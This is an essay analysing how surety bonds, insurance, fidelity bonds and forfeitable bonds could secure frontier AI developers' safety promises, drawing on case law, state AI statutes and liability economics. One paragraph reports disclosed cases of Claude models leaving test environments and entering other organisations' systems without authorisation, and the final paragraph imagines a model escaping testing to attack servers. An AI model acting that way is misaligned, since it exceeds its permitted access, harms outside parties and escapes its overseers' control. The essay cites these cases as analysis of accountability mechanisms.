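# Surety Bonds and Insurance as Guarantees of Frontier AI Developers' Future Conduct

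## What a surety bond and an insurance policy each guarantee

A surety bond and an insurance policy are both contracts in which a company, the guarantor, agrees to pay if something goes wrong. The guarantor of a surety bond pays if someone fails to do what they undertook to do, while an insurer pays for a loss that was not certain to happen. Both kinds of contract have long been common. Builders give surety bonds to the owners who hire them, importers give them to customs authorities, and most businesses of any size carry insurance against lawsuits.

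Surety bonds and insurance have both come up recently in discussions of frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for, and a guarantor with its own money at risk has a reason to examine the developer closely before backing it.

The Supreme Court of California compared the two instruments in *Cates Construction, Inc. v. Talbot Partners* (1999). Under the state's Insurance Code, an insurer agrees to compensate another party for a loss arising from "a contingent or unknown event". Under the Civil Code, a surety promises "to answer for the debt, default, or miscarriage of another". An insurance policy therefore has two parties, the insurer and the insured. A surety bond has three: the principal, who owes an obligation; the obligee, to whom it is owed; and the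 surety, who answers to the obligee if the principal fails to perform. The surety need not pay more than the maximum stated in the bond, called the penal sum.

### A payment under an insurance policy

Suppose a developer pays $300,000 for a year's liability insurance with a $10 million limit and a $1 million deductible (the figures are invented). One of its models wipes a hospital's billing records, and the hospital sues and wins $6 million. The developer pays the first $1 million and the insurer pays the other $5 million. The insurer has probably also run the developer's defence and any settlement talks, as liability insurers ordinarily do.

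An insurer generally cannot reclaim a covered loss from its own policyholder, even if the policyholder's carelessness helped to cause it, though it may charge more next year or decline to renew. It can cover these losses because it sells many policies and prices each on the odds of a claim. HUB International, an insurance broker, explains in a presentation on the website of Alaska's transport department that insurers expect losses and charge for their likelihood, while sureties expect none and charge a fee for extending credit.

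### A payment under a surety bond

The California case shows the other path, and how badly it can go. In 1989 a property developer, Talbot Partners, hired Cates Construction to build condominiums in Malibu within eight months. Talbot required a performance bond, and Transamerica Insurance Company issued one with a penal sum of $3.9 million, the full contract price. The $27,000 premium also covered a second bond for labour and materials. Transamerica had Cates sign an indemnity agreement to repay whatever Transamerica paid out in good faith.

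The building ran late, and in November 1990 Talbot told Transamerica that Cates was about to default. Cates walked off the site in December. Transamerica declined to step in, saying that Talbot and Cates had a genuine dispute about money. It did not start finishing the job until March 1991, after Cates had gone out of business, and in June Talbot's bank foreclosed on the unfinished project. The trial judge found that a proper investigation would have shown the default at once. He awarded Talbot $3,142,021 against Transamerica and Cates, mostly for the value Talbot lost through the delay.

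Transamerica argued that it had guaranteed only completion, not timely completion. The Supreme Court of California disagreed because the bond incorporated the construction contract, which made time "of the essence". A surety's exposure thus depends on the wording of the contract it guarantees. Florida's highest court had read a performance bond more narrowly in 1992, as a promise of completion only.

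The AI developer would be in Cates's place if it posted a $10 million bond with a regulator and promised to run certain safety tests before releasing a model. If it released the model without running them and the regulator proved a claim for $6 million, the surety would pay the regulator and then bill the developer for the $6 million plus the surety's costs. The developer, if solvent, would bear the full amount, whereas in the insurance example it paid only its premium and $1 million.

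Sureties rely mainly on the indemnity agreement to recover their losses, and they draft it broadly. Clark Hill's *Suretyship A Primer on Common Indemnity Agreement Provisions*, a law firm's guide for contractors, notes that "loss" often includes the surety's attorneys' fees, and that most agreements give the surety a power of attorney over the principal's affairs, which it uses mainly to settle claims. Sureties also generally want people and companies related to the principal to sign. According to *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance*, another law firm's article, a surety loses money only when the principal fails to perform and neither the principal nor these other signatories can repay the surety. An Arizona legal text, vLex's *Section 4.3.5 Comparison of Suretyship and Insurance*, adds that a surety facing a valid claim can insist that the principal pay the claim directly.

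A surety can sometimes recover its losses even when the company it bonded is bankrupt. In *Pearlman v. Reliance Insurance Co.* (1962), a surety had paid a government contractor's unpaid bills for labour and materials. The U.S. Supreme Court let it recover from money that the government had withheld from the contractor, which was by then bankrupt. Without such withheld money, an indemnity agreement with a company in Cates's condition is worth very little, and the surety bears the loss much as an insurer would.

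### Whether a surety is an insurer after all

The California justices split four to three over how much a surety bond differs from an insurance policy. A policyholder can sue an insurer in tort for refusing a claim in bad faith and can win punitive damages. Talbot wanted the same right against its surety. A jury had awarded it $28 million in punitive damages, which the Court of Appeal cut to $15 million.

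The majority struck out the whole sum. It reasoned that an obligee has protections that a policyholder lacks. The obligee chooses the form of bond it will accept, and can demand terms on interest, attorneys' fees and fixed damages for non-performance. It also keeps its own claim against the principal, which is usually worth pursuing because sureties refuse principals who look unable to pay. An owner who has paid in instalments should still hold enough of the contract money to hire another builder. The majority also worried that a surety afraid of punitive damages might pay doubtful claims and then charge them to the principal under the indemnity agreement.

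Justice Mosk, dissenting on this point, thought a property developer buys a performance bond for the same reason anyone buys casualty insurance. Like an insurer, a surety collects premiums on many risks, holds reserves and may buy reinsurance. He pointed out that the claim against the principal was worthless in this case because Cates had gone out of business, and that most states that had considered the question had allowed the tort claim.

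For a bond covering AI harm, the dissent seems to describe the practical danger better than the majority does. People hurt by a model hold no unspent contract money and cannot hire a second developer to finish the job. If the obligee is a regulator, it can dictate the bond's wording, so the majority's answer still partly applies. The regulator would have to use that power, because the default rules are slow. California's regulations give a surety 60 days to accept or deny a claim, compared with 40 for an insurer, on the ground that a surety must sort out conflicting accounts from the principal and the obligee.

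### Deliberate wrongdoing

A developer might break a safety promise by accident, or deliberately to release a product sooner. Insurance is poorly suited to deliberate breaches. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code expresses a public policy against insuring people for their own wilful wrongs, and insurers commonly exclude such wrongs from their policies.

Sureties have tried to invoke that rule and failed. In the California Court of Appeal's *Washington Internat. Ins. Co. v. Superior (G. K. Backlund, Inc.) Court* (1998), Backlund claimed on a public works payment bond, including an interest penalty of 2 per cent a month. The surety objected that paying the penalty would amount to insuring the contractor's allegedly wilful misconduct. The court held the surety liable. This result makes sense where the surety can recover from the contractor, because the contractor still pays in the end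 and the bond only ensures that the victim does not have to wait for the money.

Some bonds specifically cover deliberate violations. A California opinion published by FindLaw concerns a $5,000 bond that a contractor had to hold to keep its licence. By statute, the bond benefits anyone damaged by the contractor's "willful and deliberate violation" of the licensing law. The court rejected a supplier's argument that the surety was liable for the contractor's default under the sections the supplier cited. A surety on a statutory bond owes only what the statute lists. A bond for an AI developer would therefore need to name the deliberate breaches it is meant to cover.

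### Fidelity bonds and AI agents

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as placing orders or moving money, with little supervision. It makes an unpromising principal. It owns nothing and cannot sign an indemnity agreement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for technical controls that would stop an agent from breaching an agreement at all, observes that the law does not generally recognise an agent as a person who must answer for a breach, though the people and companies behind it may be liable. (Writers on AI agents, that paper included, often use "principal" for the person or organisation the agent serves. In the law of bonds the principal is the party whose performance the surety backs.)

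The fidelity bond avoids this problem. An employer buys one from an insurer to cover losses from employees' dishonesty, such as a cashier stealing from the till. The cashier is not a party to the bond, signs nothing and need not own anything. The same arrangement works if an agent takes the cashier's place and the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work, takes the employer's. The fidelity bond is therefore the closest existing model for covering an agent's misconduct, although the Supreme Court of California treats it as nearer to insurance than to suretyship.

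A fidelity bond fits an AI agent less well in two ways. "Dishonesty" describes a human state of mind, so an insurer and a deployer would probably have to define misconduct by what the agent did. The bond also covers the employer's own loss, so if an agent drained a stranger's bank account, the stranger would have to seek compensation from the deployer or its liability insurer.

Whether the guarantor can withdraw matters for any promise about future conduct, and it depends largely on the contract's wording. Transamerica's obligation under the Malibu bond would become void only if Cates performed promptly and faithfully. *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance* describes sureties reviewing a contractor and deciding whether to keep providing bonds or to "cancel bonds if possible", which implies that they cannot always cancel. Licence bonds, which run for years, more often allow the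 surety to withdraw after giving notice.

| | Insurance policy | Surety bond | Fidelity bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two: insurer and insured | Three: surety, principal and obligee | Two: insurer and employer |
| Who finally bears the loss | The insurer, above the deductible and up to the limit | The principal; the surety if the principal cannot repay | The insurer, above the deductible and up to the limit |
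| Deliberate wrongdoing | Insurers commonly exclude the insured's own | The surety may have to answer for the principal's | The insurer pays for the employee's dishonesty |
| Can the guarantor cancel? | Depends on the policy and on insurance law; it can usually decline to renew | Depends on the bond; often not while the bonded work is under way | Depends on the policy and on insurance law |

### Three terms from economics

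Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A cyclist whose policy replaces a stolen bicycle in full may stop carrying a heavy lock. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats moral hazard as something any safety benefit of insurance must overcome, and lists insurers' usual tools for reducing it, including deductibles, individually priced premiums and monitoring. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm.) A surety bond creates less moral hazard because the principal must reimburse the surety for any claims paid.

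Adverse selection occurs when riskier parties buy more cover because the guarantor cannot tell them from safer ones. For example, people who often drop their phones are the most eager to buy screen insurance. The shop has to charge enough to cover their claims, so careful owners find the insurance too expensive and go without. An AI developer similarly knows its own test results better than any outsider, and disclosure rules exist partly to narrow such gaps.

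A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for all the harm it may cause. A driver with no savings or insurance can put someone in hospital for a year, and the victim will recover almost nothing by suing. Trout applies the idea to firms: a company can't lose more than its assets, so potential liabilities beyond that amount give it no further reason to take care. This is a particular problem for surety bonds because the surety relies on the principal to repay it. The surety will be least willing to cover harms large enough to bankrupt the principal, which are the harms for which the public would most want a guarantor.

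A catastrophe bond, despite its name, works differently from a surety bond. An insurer, or a company that needs cover, arranges the sale of securities to investors, who put up money and collect interest on it. If a defined disaster, such as a hurricane above a set strength, strikes before the securities mature, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the losses. No one in the arrangement promises to behave in a particular way, and the investors have no right to be repaid afterwards.

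### What exists for AI

Insurers sell cover for AI risks, but the limits are small compared with the losses people fear from frontier models. Larger schemes are still proposals. For example, Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a mutual, an insurer owned by the frontier companies it would insure. Experimental collateral schemes also exist for AI agents. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines escrow, collateral and an optional underwriter. The paper compares this scheme with performance bonds in construction.

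No frontier developer appears to have posted a surety bond for its conduct. Searches of the web, the news and research papers in early December 2026 found none, although a bond in a private contract might not have shown up. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a summary of American requirements by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, does not mention bonds either. The duties he describes include publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents in California and, from 2028, undergoing annual independent audits in Illinois.

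## Which promises about future conduct can be secured, and what triggers payment

In the Malibu case, a judge could compare the construction contract with the unfinished building and decide whether Cates had breached it. A guarantor would need an AI developer's promises to be checkable in much the same way. Someone must be entitled to claim, outsiders must be able to establish a breach, and the parties must know who decides disputes and when the guarantor's obligation ends. The event that makes payment due is called the trigger.

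A developer can make three kinds of promise about its future conduct. A procedural promise commits it to taking a step, such as running a test or giving an auditor access. A behavioural promise commits it to staying within a limit, for example by not deploying a model above a stated risk level, or by keeping agents inside the systems they have permission to use. An outcome promise commits it to paying if harm occurs.

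| | Procedural | Behavioural | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible obligee | A regulator or large customer | A regulator, a customer, or a rival that made the same promise | Injured people, or a public body claiming for them |
| Proof of breach | A missing document | Test scores, release dates, access logs | The harm, its cost and the model's part in it |
| Who decides | The obligee, with an arbitrator for excuses | An outside evaluator, then an arbitrator | A court, unless the parties settle |
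| How long the guarantee must last | The deadline plus some months to claim | Until the records are likely to have come out, probably years | As long as harm could still appear |

### Developers' safety frameworks

Most published promises about frontier models are in safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

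These are behavioural promises, and their wording leaves most of the judgement to the developer. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but gives no figure for what is sufficient. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility. xAI outlines quantitative thresholds and procedures in its framework, but barely commits to them, since it describes them as ones it "may utilize". A surety backing any of these promises would be relying on the developer's assessment of its own conduct.

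The parties could base the promise on a measurement instead of an adjective. For example, a developer could promise not to release any model that completes more than 20 per cent of a named set of hacking tasks, as run by a named outside evaluator, until that evaluator certifies certain safeguards. A score above 20 per cent and a release date before certification would then prove a breach. But the score is only a proxy for the danger. A developer could tune a model to score low on the test, and tasks that are hard for models now may become easy within a year. The bond would therefore need a rule for replacing the test, and whoever chose the new test would in effect decide what the developer had promised.

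A promise that agents will stay within "authorised scope" could be made concrete in a similar way, by defining the scope as a list of systems and having someone other than the developer keep the connection logs. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. If the developer had promised that its agents would connect only to listed systems, each case would be a breach, whatever the model was trying to do. The bond should probably pay less for a harmless stray connection than for a break-in, or no surety would write it.

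Frameworks also change, and all twelve provide for their own revision. In December 2025, METR counted Anthropic among the eight developers with conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

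A bond could have made that change cost Anthropic money, but only if it had secured a dated version of the framework and was still in force when Anthropic revised it. The surety would also want a say in any revision, since changing the guaranteed obligation without its consent can release it from the bond. The newer position would be harder to bond than the old one because, to prove a breach, the obligee would have to show how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was, which depends partly on models they have not released.

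### Duties under state law

State law has turned some of these voluntary promises into duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, imposes the same duty on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting in January 2028. A developer that fails to comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

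Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, find the Act broadly similar to the California and New York laws, except that only Illinois requires an independent audit every year. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds no independent audit requirement in either New York or California.

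The state's attorney general is the natural obligee for a bond on these duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits under them, and only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under that state's law. A bond that only guaranteed payment of the fines would add little, because a company with $500 million in revenue can pay $3 million. A bond would be more useful if it paid more or sooner than a lawsuit would.

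The Illinois penalty may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since they write the frameworks themselves and pay if they break them. A bond on whatever the developer chose to publish would create the same incentive. To avoid this, the obligee would have to write the promise as well as the bond.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of it.

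The accord attaches no penalty to any of this. It has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It runs to 308 words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, and the White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord could still be enforced, because the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise. The commission would investigate after the breach, with no money set aside beforehand.

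CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to some dates. They are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. A surety could back that promise if anyone had a right to claim under it, since a company either has a signed engagement letter by that date or does not. The other commitments are weaker. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027, so a company that tries and fails has arguably kept its word. "Minimum internal standards" are due by the same day, but a company could meet that deadline with a page of generalities.

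### Promises to pay for harm

An outcome promise avoids disputes about what the developer should have done, since a guarantor could agree to pay whether or not anyone was careless, but it leads to disputes about causation instead. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. If a gang plans an attack on a water plant using a model, textbooks and an insider, a court could spend years deciding whether the model contributed "materially".

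Ordinary insurance is poorly suited to harm that occurs years after the conduct that caused it. An occurrence policy pays for injuries that happen during the policy year, and a claims-made policy pays for claims that arrive during it. Suppose a developer skips a test on a model in 2027, and a customer uses the model to poison people in 2030. Neither policy would normally pay if it covered only 2027. Any 2030 insurer would bear the loss, while the insurer that examined the developer's conduct in 2027 would lose nothing. A guarantee of the 2027 conduct should therefore cover the models released that year and stay open to claims for a fixed number of years afterwards. Catastrophe bonds avoid the need to prove fault, but they do not single out the developer whose conduct caused the disaster.

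### A bond for an annual audit

The Illinois audit duty is the best candidate for a bond among the promises described here, because the Act already sets out much of the detail. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The lead auditor signs a report that states whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations.

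In plain words, a bond for 2028 might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> The Developer will hire an auditor who meets the requirements of the Illinois Act by 31 March 2028, and will give the auditor every item listed in Schedule A. The Attorney General must receive the auditor's signed report, with its conclusions unredacted, by 31 December 2028. An unfavourable report does not breach this bond. If the report does not arrive on time, or the auditor certifies that the Developer withheld a listed item for more than 30 days, the Surety will pay the State the cost of a replacement audit and $50,000 for each day of delay, up to $10 million in all. The Surety will pay within 30 days of a written demand. If the Developer claims that the auditor caused the delay, a named arbitrator will decide within those 30 days. The State may make a demand until 31 December 2029, and the Surety may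 not cancel before then. The Developer will repay the Surety under a separate agreement.

The deadline for the report goes beyond the Act's requirements. The Act requires the developer to retain an auditor annually and to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but sets no date for finishing the audit. The line about unredacted conclusions also goes beyond the Act, which lets the developer redact even the copy it sends to the Attorney General.

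A bad report does not trigger payment. If it did, one adverse sentence from the auditor could cost the developer $10 million, and both the developer and the surety would press the auditor to leave it out. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected during the Illinois debate that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News reports. That objection is a reason not to tie payment to the findings, but it matters much less when payment depends on whether a signed report exists.

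The drawback of this clarity is that the bond secures an audit but not its quality, since the developer picks the auditor and could pick an undemanding one. A replacement audit is also a weaker remedy than a replacement builder, because a second auditor still needs the developer's files and cooperation. The daily sum is meant for a developer that refuses access to every auditor.

### A bond for "safe development"

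Suppose a bond requires only that the developer "develop its models safely." A criminal uses one of the models to write software that shuts down a hospital. The developer had run every test in its framework, and its filters had stopped thousands of similar requests. The hospital's expert thinks the filters were plainly inadequate, while the developer's expert thinks no one could have done better. The bond contains no standard for resolving this disagreement, so a court would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. This would be an ordinary negligence case with the surety as an extra defendant, and liability insurance is already the usual way to pay for such cases.

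The surety could not sensibly price the promise either, because it could not tell how many past releases would have counted as breaches. The developer could also never finish performing the promise, because no later date would prove that a model's development was safe. Cates, by contrast, could have completed the condominiums and had its bond released.

### Environmental assurance bonds

*A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes a bond that avoids the problem of defining a breach. A firm planning something with uncertain environmental effects would first deposit the best current estimate of the worst damage it might do. The deposit would earn interest, and the firm would get it back as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. If damage occurred, the deposit would pay for it. The burden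 of proof would shift to the firm, so the public would not have to show that the firm did wrong. The firm would also have a reason to pay for research that would reduce the worst-case estimate.

Holding a frontier AI developer's money until it has shown that its model is harmless is attractive because nobody would have to define "safe". The nearest AI schemes are the Agentic Risk Standard, which puts collateral behind agents' work, and Dattani's mutual, which would pool developers' losses. Neither holds a developer's money on this condition.

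*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1993) raises objections that apply at least as strongly to AI. One is that a deposit ties up capital. Even a deposit of $1 billion, the minimum property damage that Illinois classifies as catastrophic, would equal two years' revenue for a developer at the Act's $500 million threshold. A surety bond ties up less capital because the developer pays a fee instead of depositing the full amount, though a surety worried about the risk may demand collateral.

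Disputes over whether a developer has breached its promise can arise again when it asks for its bond to be released. A mining company can support such a request with water samples from a known site, but it is much less clear what evidence a developer could offer that a model, once copied onto thousands of machines, will do no harm later.

The third objection is that the party holding the bond may be tempted to claim it wrongly. Illinois is a mild example, because only the Attorney General may sue under the Act and the penalties go into a fund bearing the Attorney General's name. The office would not necessarily bring bad cases, but for a bond worth hundreds of millions of dollars, it would be prudent to have a neutral arbitrator decide the claim and to send the money to someone other than the claimant. The temptation is greatest with an on-demand guarantee, under which the guarantor pays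 as soon as the obligee presents a specified document and the parties argue afterwards. The audit bond described above carries some of that risk in exchange for faster payment.

### The law's limits on penalties

Common-law courts are reluctant to enforce contract terms that punish a breach, which makes it harder to use a large bond to deter a developer from misconduct. Shogren and his co-authors also noted this further obstacle. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, lets parties fix damages in advance only if the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. A penalty in a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss the breach caused. So the penal sum, despite its name, is ordinarily a ceiling on compensation. English law is looser, and since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015) a court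 will enforce the agreed sum if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it.

Under the audit bond, the cost of a replacement audit is plainly compensation. The $50,000 a day is easier to challenge as a penalty, because the state would have to defend it as a fair estimate of some loss, perhaps the cost of supervising an unaudited developer more closely. A private customer would find the daily sum even harder to defend, because its provable loss from a missing audit report may be close to zero.

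A legislature has more freedom to require that a fixed sum be forfeited without proof of loss. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a statute had required a railway company to give Rhode Island a $100,000 bond to complete its line by a certain date. The company missed the date, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the state's claim to the full sum without proof of loss. A bond meant to deter a frontier developer as well as compensate for the harm it causes would therefore be more likely to be enforceable if a statute set the amount to be forfeited.

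## How a guarantee changes a developer's incentives

A large forfeiture deters a developer only if the developer has the money to lose. Lawsuits have the same weakness, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard economic model of it.

### Care by a firm that cannot pay in full

Suppose that a firm with assets A might cause an accident that does harm L, and that the law makes it pay whether or not it was careless. The firm chooses a level of care x, which costs c(x) and leaves a probability p(x) of an accident. Society is best off if the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

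c(x) + p(x) · L

The firm, however, minimises the cost of care plus what it expects to pay:

c(x) + p(x) · min(L, A)

Here min(L, A) is the smaller of the harm, L, and the firm's assets, A. A firm that can pay for all the harm takes the right amount of care. A firm whose assets equal a fifth of the harm counts only a fifth of the benefit of reducing risk, so it spends too little on care. Shavell proves that a firm with few enough assets takes no care. Such firms also take up activities they should avoid. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

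### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that its models will cause $100 billion of harm. Longer testing before each release would cost $300 million a year and halve that chance. The testing is worth $500 million a year to society (0.5 per cent of $100 billion), so the developer ought to do it.

Without a guarantee, the developer would lose only its $20 billion in an accident. The precaution would save it 0.5 per cent of $20 billion, or $100 million a year, so it would not take the precaution.

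Now suppose the developer has insurance for the full $100 billion, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss. If the insurer can see whether the developer takes the precaution, it charges $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The saving more than pays for the testing. If the insurer cannot see this, it charges the same either way, so the developer saves nothing and would skip even a $50 million precaution that it would have taken without insurance.

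With a $100 billion surety bond, the surety pays the victims and then takes the developer's $20 billion under the indemnity agreement. The developer still loses everything in an accident, so it keeps its original $100 million incentive to take the precaution even if the surety charges a flat premium. The surety bears the other $80 billion, and the precaution cuts its expected loss from $800 million a year to $400 million. If the surety passes that saving on through a lower premium, the developer gains $500 million a year in all from the precaution.

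| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the developer each year | Does it spend the $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $100 million | No |
| Full insurance, priced on observed care | $500 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Surety bond, flat premium | $100 million | No |
| Surety bond, priced on observed care | $500 million | Yes |

The effect of a guarantee on the developer's incentives therefore depends on what the guarantor can observe. A bond has a modest advantage over insurance when the guarantor sees only part of what the developer does. For a precaution to pay for itself, an insurer must pass on 60 per cent of the reduction in its expected loss to the developer, while a surety must pass on only half.

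That advantage comes from leaving the developer's own money at risk. An insurance policy could do the same with a deductible equal to everything the developer owns. According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours roughly this kind of cover, which would start only once the company's assets have run out. The $80 billion that the developer could never repay is effectively insurance, and a conventional surety would refuse to provide it.

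Shavell found more generally that if the law compels firms to buy full cover, they take the right amount of care when insurers can observe it and none when insurers can't. In his example, a utility worth $200 million must carry a $1 billion policy. It might cut back on inspections and staff training that its insurer can't see, although it might have paid for them if it were uninsured and had its own $200 million at stake. He notes that insurers can check fairly easily that a firm has installed a safety device but have more trouble checking how people behave. Much of a frontier developer's care is behaviour, such as how hard its staff look for dangerous capabilities and whether managers delay a release when staff find one.

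Compulsory insurance with a flat premium can still prevent a bad release, even if it makes developers careless about the releases that go ahead. Suppose the developer's models would earn $600 million a year but, without the precaution, the expected harm is $1 billion. Uninsured, the developer expects accidents to cost it only $200 million a year, so it releases the models. A flat premium of $1 billion would make the release unprofitable.

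The example also assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was at fault. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took enough care would owe nothing. If courts accepted the longer testing as enough, the precaution would save the uninsured developer its entire expected liability of 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million. That is twice the saving under strict liability but still less than the precaution costs. A developer would need $30 billion in assets for the precaution to be worth its cost, compared with $60 billion under strict liability. This gain depends on courts knowing how much testing is enough, which would be hard to settle for a frontier model.

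### Whether a developer would buy the cover

The developer in the example would not choose to buy full insurance. The precaution and a fair premium would together cost it $800 million a year, whereas going uninsured costs it an expected $200 million. Four-fifths of the premium would cover harm beyond what the developer could pay. The surety bond also comes to $800 million, including the developer's expected repayments to the surety.

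Shavell shows that a judgment-proof firm that is indifferent to risk never buys cover, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed some threshold. Trout treats firms as typically indifferent to risk and concludes that judgment-proof firms will insure only if the law requires it. A large customer might also insist on cover, but would probably care more about its own losses than about harm to strangers.

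The law could instead require developers to hold more assets. In the example, a $60 billion requirement would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer, without anyone having to monitor its care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may shut out firms that have few assets but whose activities are socially worthwhile. The rule would exclude the $20 billion developer even if its models earned it $2 billion a year and, with the precaution, cost society only $800 million a year.

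### A bond forfeited for a breach

Liability for a catastrophe is an inefficient way to motivate a developer because the catastrophe is so unlikely. A bond on a specific promise can work with much less money, since the developer can lose it for breaking the promise even if no one is hurt.

Economists usually trace the idea to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, who considered making officials post bonds that they would lose if caught taking bribes. Let G be the gain from a breach, d the probability of detection and B the bond. Breaking the promise doesn't pay if

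d · B ≥ G

In the worked example, an uninsured developer gains $200 million a year by skipping the precaution, which saves it $300 million and adds only $100 million to its expected losses. A $2 billion bond would remove that gain if the developer had promised to take the precaution and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught skipping it. To remove the gain through liability alone, the developer would need to have $60 billion of its own assets at stake. With a bond, however, someone has to specify the right precaution in advance and be able to prove that the developer skipped it.

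The developer must also bear the $2 billion loss itself. If it has only $500 million left when the surety asks for repayment, a 10 per cent chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $50 million, and the breach is still profitable. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish being unable to pay from escaping detection, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. A larger bond can make up for poor detection only if the developer can afford to lose it.

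Better detection reduces the bond needed. If the chance of being caught were 50 per cent, a $400 million bond would be enough. In principle, a regulator could spend almost nothing on detection and demand an enormous bond. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, derive this result for employers worried about theft and shirking, then ask why employers do nearly the opposite. Workers rarely post bonds, yet about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division.

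Dickens and colleagues find the most plausible explanations to be that the law restricts penalty clauses and that harsh punishments damage morale. The legal restriction would affect a developer's bond too, unless a statute set the forfeiture. Morale seems less relevant to a contract between a company and a regulator.

They doubt that the risk of false accusations explains much of what employers do, but that risk would be harder to dismiss for a developer with billions at stake. Suppose a developer that keeps its promise still has a 2 per cent chance each year of being wrongly found in breach. Breaking the promise then raises its chance of losing the bond by only 8 percentage points, from 2 to 10 per cent, so the bond has to rise from $2 billion to $2.5 billion to deter a breach. An honest developer would expect to lose 2 per cent of that, or $50 million, a year.

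Another risk is that whoever holds the bond could abuse the threat of forfeiture, even without receiving the money. Sending forfeited money to a charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, removes the holder's direct gain from a false claim, but an employer could still threaten to forfeit a worker's bond unless the worker accepted lower pay. A regulator could likewise use the threat to extract concessions that a developer had never promised, so having a neutral arbitrator matters more than where the money goes.

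### When insurers reduce harm on balance

So far, this section has assumed that only a shortage of assets distorts the developer's judgement. Trout considers more reasons why firms take too little care, and proposes judging insurance in two steps. The first is to assess how poor firms' incentives are without insurance, since worse incentives leave insurers more room to improve them. The second is to assess whether insurers' efforts to improve them outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. If firms take better care than they would have done uninsured, insurance has what he calls a "net regulatory effect".

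Four things affect the second step: the kinds of policyholder, risk and insurer, and the structure of the insurance market. Insurers put more effort into large commercial clients than into consumers. They also investigate more beforehand when a policy is large and the risk catastrophic, because they can't wait to learn the odds from claims.

An insurer can fail badly at making a developer safer, because it saves money whenever the developer's liability falls, even if harm does not. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about their clients. He thinks strict liability would help, since it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

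He expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that injure strangers. If a chatbot invents answers, the developer has a commercial reason to fix it because customers can go elsewhere. But if a model escapes during testing and attacks other companies' servers, the victims may never have been customers, so they would have no business to withdraw.

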